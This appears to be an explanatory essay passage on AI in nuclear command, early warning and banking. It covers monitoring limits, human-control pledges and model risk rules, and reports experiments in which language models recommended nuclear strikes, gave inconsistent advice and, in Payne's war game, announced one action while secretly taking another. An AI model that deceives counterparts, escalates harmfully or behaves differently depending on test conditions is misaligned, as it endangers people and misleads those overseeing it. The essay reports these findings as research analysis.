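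By late 2026, researchers could sometimes identify afterwards what had caused a model's answer, and could catch some problems while the model was running, but they could not show that they had found everything. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

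### Two views of AI in nuclear command

Podvig, whose reconstruction of the June 1980 alerts strongly criticised the officers' checklists, doubts that AI is the main issue. People already make nuclear decisions using information that computers have processed, and he suspects that AI may differ from older software only in degree. He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more. If planners assume that an attack could come at any minute, they will write procedures based on that assumption, and it will also influence the judgment of the people who follow them.

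He suggests this tentatively, and one of his examples counts against it. He imagines that SAC's officers in 1980 had seen a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of a row of digits. In that case, calling NORAD might not have settled anything, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its assessment.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), an essay for the Nautilus Institute, an American research group, she argued that only the most rigorous methods belong there. This rules out "unassurable technologies like AI", and also ordinary software wherever simpler hardware would be easier to trust.

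Her main point is that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, the movement produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew it would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. In another case, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test required. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software, which was designed to pick whichever missile had the best position, fired a live one instead.

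In 2005, analysts used a method Leveson had developed to look for ways the American missile defence system might launch an interceptor by accident. In the fictional version of the system they used to illustrate their findings, commands meant for a test could reach live launchers, because there was a short delay before the control computer registered that the launchers were no longer connected to a simulator. A quarter of a century earlier, a test attack had appeared on NORAD's live screens.

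None of these examples involves AI. They fit Podvig's view that the whole arrangement matters more than any one component. Leveson's case against AI needs a further premise. Engineers can analyse how parts will interact only if they can state what each part will do, and nobody can yet do that for a large learned model. I find no good answer to this problem in the interpretability research of 2026, and the researchers themselves do not offer their work as a guarantee.

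Her reading of history is weaker. She credits the absence of a nuclear accident mostly to very conservative engineering. That is fair for the mechanical devices that stop bombs going off by accident, but it hardly applies to the warning system, which ran tests on live computers and sent messages without standard error checks.

The two views lead to different advice mainly where an AI system would be one of several sources of information. A well-designed network, with raw sensor data on a separate screen and no rush to respond, might tolerate an unreliable AI system. Where officers would have nothing to check the system's output against, Leveson's ban is the safer policy.

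### Could AI reduce false alerts?

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green warned about automation bias and machines that fight too fast for people to follow. But they also argued that automated systems, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

A learning system for missile warning would have the advantage of many harmless events to train on, including those behind most of NORAD's missile display conferences. There are no examples of a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to use test launches and simulations instead.

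The earlier arithmetic about false alerts shows what such a filter might achieve. With 2,500 false displays for every real attack, suppose that it removes 90% of the false ones and wrongly removes 1% of real attacks. The odds that a remaining warning is real are then:

0.99 / (2,500 × 0.1) ≈ 1/253

Officers would benefit from facing a tenth as many false alerts. But each remaining alert would still almost certainly be false, and the officers would have had less practice at dismissing them. They might also trust a warning more because it had passed the filter.

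It also matters where the filter sits in the warning system. Better analysis of the sensor data would not have helped in June 1980, because the error arose at a later stage. And if a model combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment, officers who see only that assessment lose the independent check that reassured officers in 1980.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several recent experiments have tested what language models recommend in a nuclear crisis. The largest is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. It tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced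 380,560 answers.

In 76 of the scenarios, each model had to choose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers, and nuclear threats were much more common. Together, the two nuclear options made up between 8% and 23% of a model's answers, with the lowest share from ERNIE and the highest from GLM, both Chinese models.

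The models' inconsistency is more troubling than the averages. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% they were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, and the researchers left this feature on and shuffled the order of the options. An adviser who asked only once would not have known that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency does not show that a model is cautious, since Google's Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

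The country being advised also made a large difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries' nuclear policies differ. They had no human answers for comparison, and multiple-choice questions leave out much of what real advisers do, such as asking for more information.

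In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders against each other in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

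GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the circumstances. In games without a stated deadline, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. A developer who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it reliably restrained.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, but random accidents built into the game escalated both to all-out war.

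The rules of Payne's game explain some of this aggression. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won. The models had not trained on the game, but its scoring raises the problem that Wiener saw in using war games to teach machines. Twenty-one games are also too few for precise percentages. The results are better evidence that a deadline can change a model's behaviour than that a model would recommend nuclear strikes in a real crisis.

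The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest between two sides, Alpha and Beta, in which Alpha can win at once by launching a nuclear weapon, without retaliation. The instructions tell the model that its leaders expect to win, and don't mention civilians or ethics. In one version, Alpha already controls 55% of the resources and Beta only 10%, so Alpha has little reason to launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

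Some researchers draw a more hopeful conclusion from this sensitivity. In an earlier experiment, five models had run imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions, and all were prone to sudden escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes to the experiment's set-up reduced escalation substantially. But if small changes can make a model more cautious, other small changes can presumably undo that, perhaps without anyone noticing.

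Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments. None of the experiments measured the ability to tell a false warning from a real one, which was the skill that mattered in 1980 and 1983.

### What the pledges leave out

Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The best-known pledge came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

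This was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. But they signed no treaty, did not define human control and set up no way to check compliance. Their statement covers the decision but not the warnings, summaries and lists of options that a leader reads before making it.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It called on nuclear-armed states to declare that such systems would stay under human control and oversight and would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The United States and Russia voted against it, and the assembly's resolutions on such matters are not binding. A system that only advises could also satisfy the resolution while still shaping the decision, as long as someone nominally oversaw it.

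The US Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It named the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order. These safeguards concern what happens after an order is given, but a false alert does its damage before then. A 2023 bill, which lapsed, also dealt with the launch. It would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

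The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went furthest, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as those critical to carrying them out. But a later administration can replace that policy. The review also did not specify what the human must be able to check, so an officer who forwards an AI system's assessment without the time or data to question it would still count as a human in the loop.

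Military leaders want AI for this kind of work. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which had taken over SAC's nuclear role, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders absorb information and decide faster, but must never make the decisions for them. Suppose that a president has seven minutes to decide and reads a one-page summary of the sensor data in which an AI model has wrongly described an attack as confirmed. The president could order a launch because of that error, even though a person made the decision, as all of these pledges require.

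### Models that bankers cannot explain

Banks use machine-learning models to detect fraud, set prices and decide who gets a loan, and regulators have had to ask how a bank can take responsibility for a model its staff do not understand. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of financial firms that used AI said they only partly understood the technology, often because they had bought it from someone else. About a third said they understood it completely.

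In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms might come to rely on the same few models or the same data. A shared weakness could then lead them all to misjudge a risk at once. AT&T's switches failed together in 1990 because they shared a flaw. Dead telephone lines made that failure obvious, but the losses from a bad lending model might take years to appear.

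Supervisors usually respond with model risk management. American bank regulators set the pattern in 2011 by asking for "effective challenge" of a bank's models by people who were well informed, independent of the developers and able to get changes made. In Britain, rules in force since May 2024 require larger banks that use approved internal models to list all their models, rank them by risk, have them independently checked and make a named senior manager responsible. Canada published a guideline in September 2025 that explicitly covers AI and takes effect in May 2027. Singapore's central bank proposed its own guidelines in November 2025.

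Such rules largely assume that somebody can explain the model. Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, examined how hard this can be in *Managing Explanations* (2025). The usual techniques estimate how much each input contributed to a result, for example by changing an applicant's income slightly and seeing whether the answer changes. These estimates can be inaccurate or unstable. The paper suggests that regulators might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank using it limits the risk in other ways, such as by monitoring it more closely, having people oversee it and restricting where it is used.

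This is a reasonable trade for many banking decisions, because banks can validate the program through experience, as Lederberg recommended in 1976. A lender with 100,000 loans soon learns whether a model predicts defaults well. But that evidence is limited to the conditions in which it was collected. A model trained in prosperous years has not been tested in a crash, just as the Bank of New York's software had not been tested on a day as busy as the record Wednesday.

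Good average results also don't help an applicant whom the model has wrongly refused. American lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, which is hard to do honestly if nobody knows them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and requires that the people overseeing it be able to understand its limits and override it. They are also supposed to stay aware of automation bias, although in Skitka's experiments explaining the bias to people reduced only one of the two kinds of error. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's high-risk rules.

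In January 2026 the British House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests built around AI. Regulators could use such tests to study how firms and markets would cope if AI systems failed or all reacted in the same way, without first having to explain how any model works.

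Since 2018, EU firms that trade by algorithm have had to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, whether or not anyone can explain the algorithm's decisions. This ability would have helped Knight Capital.
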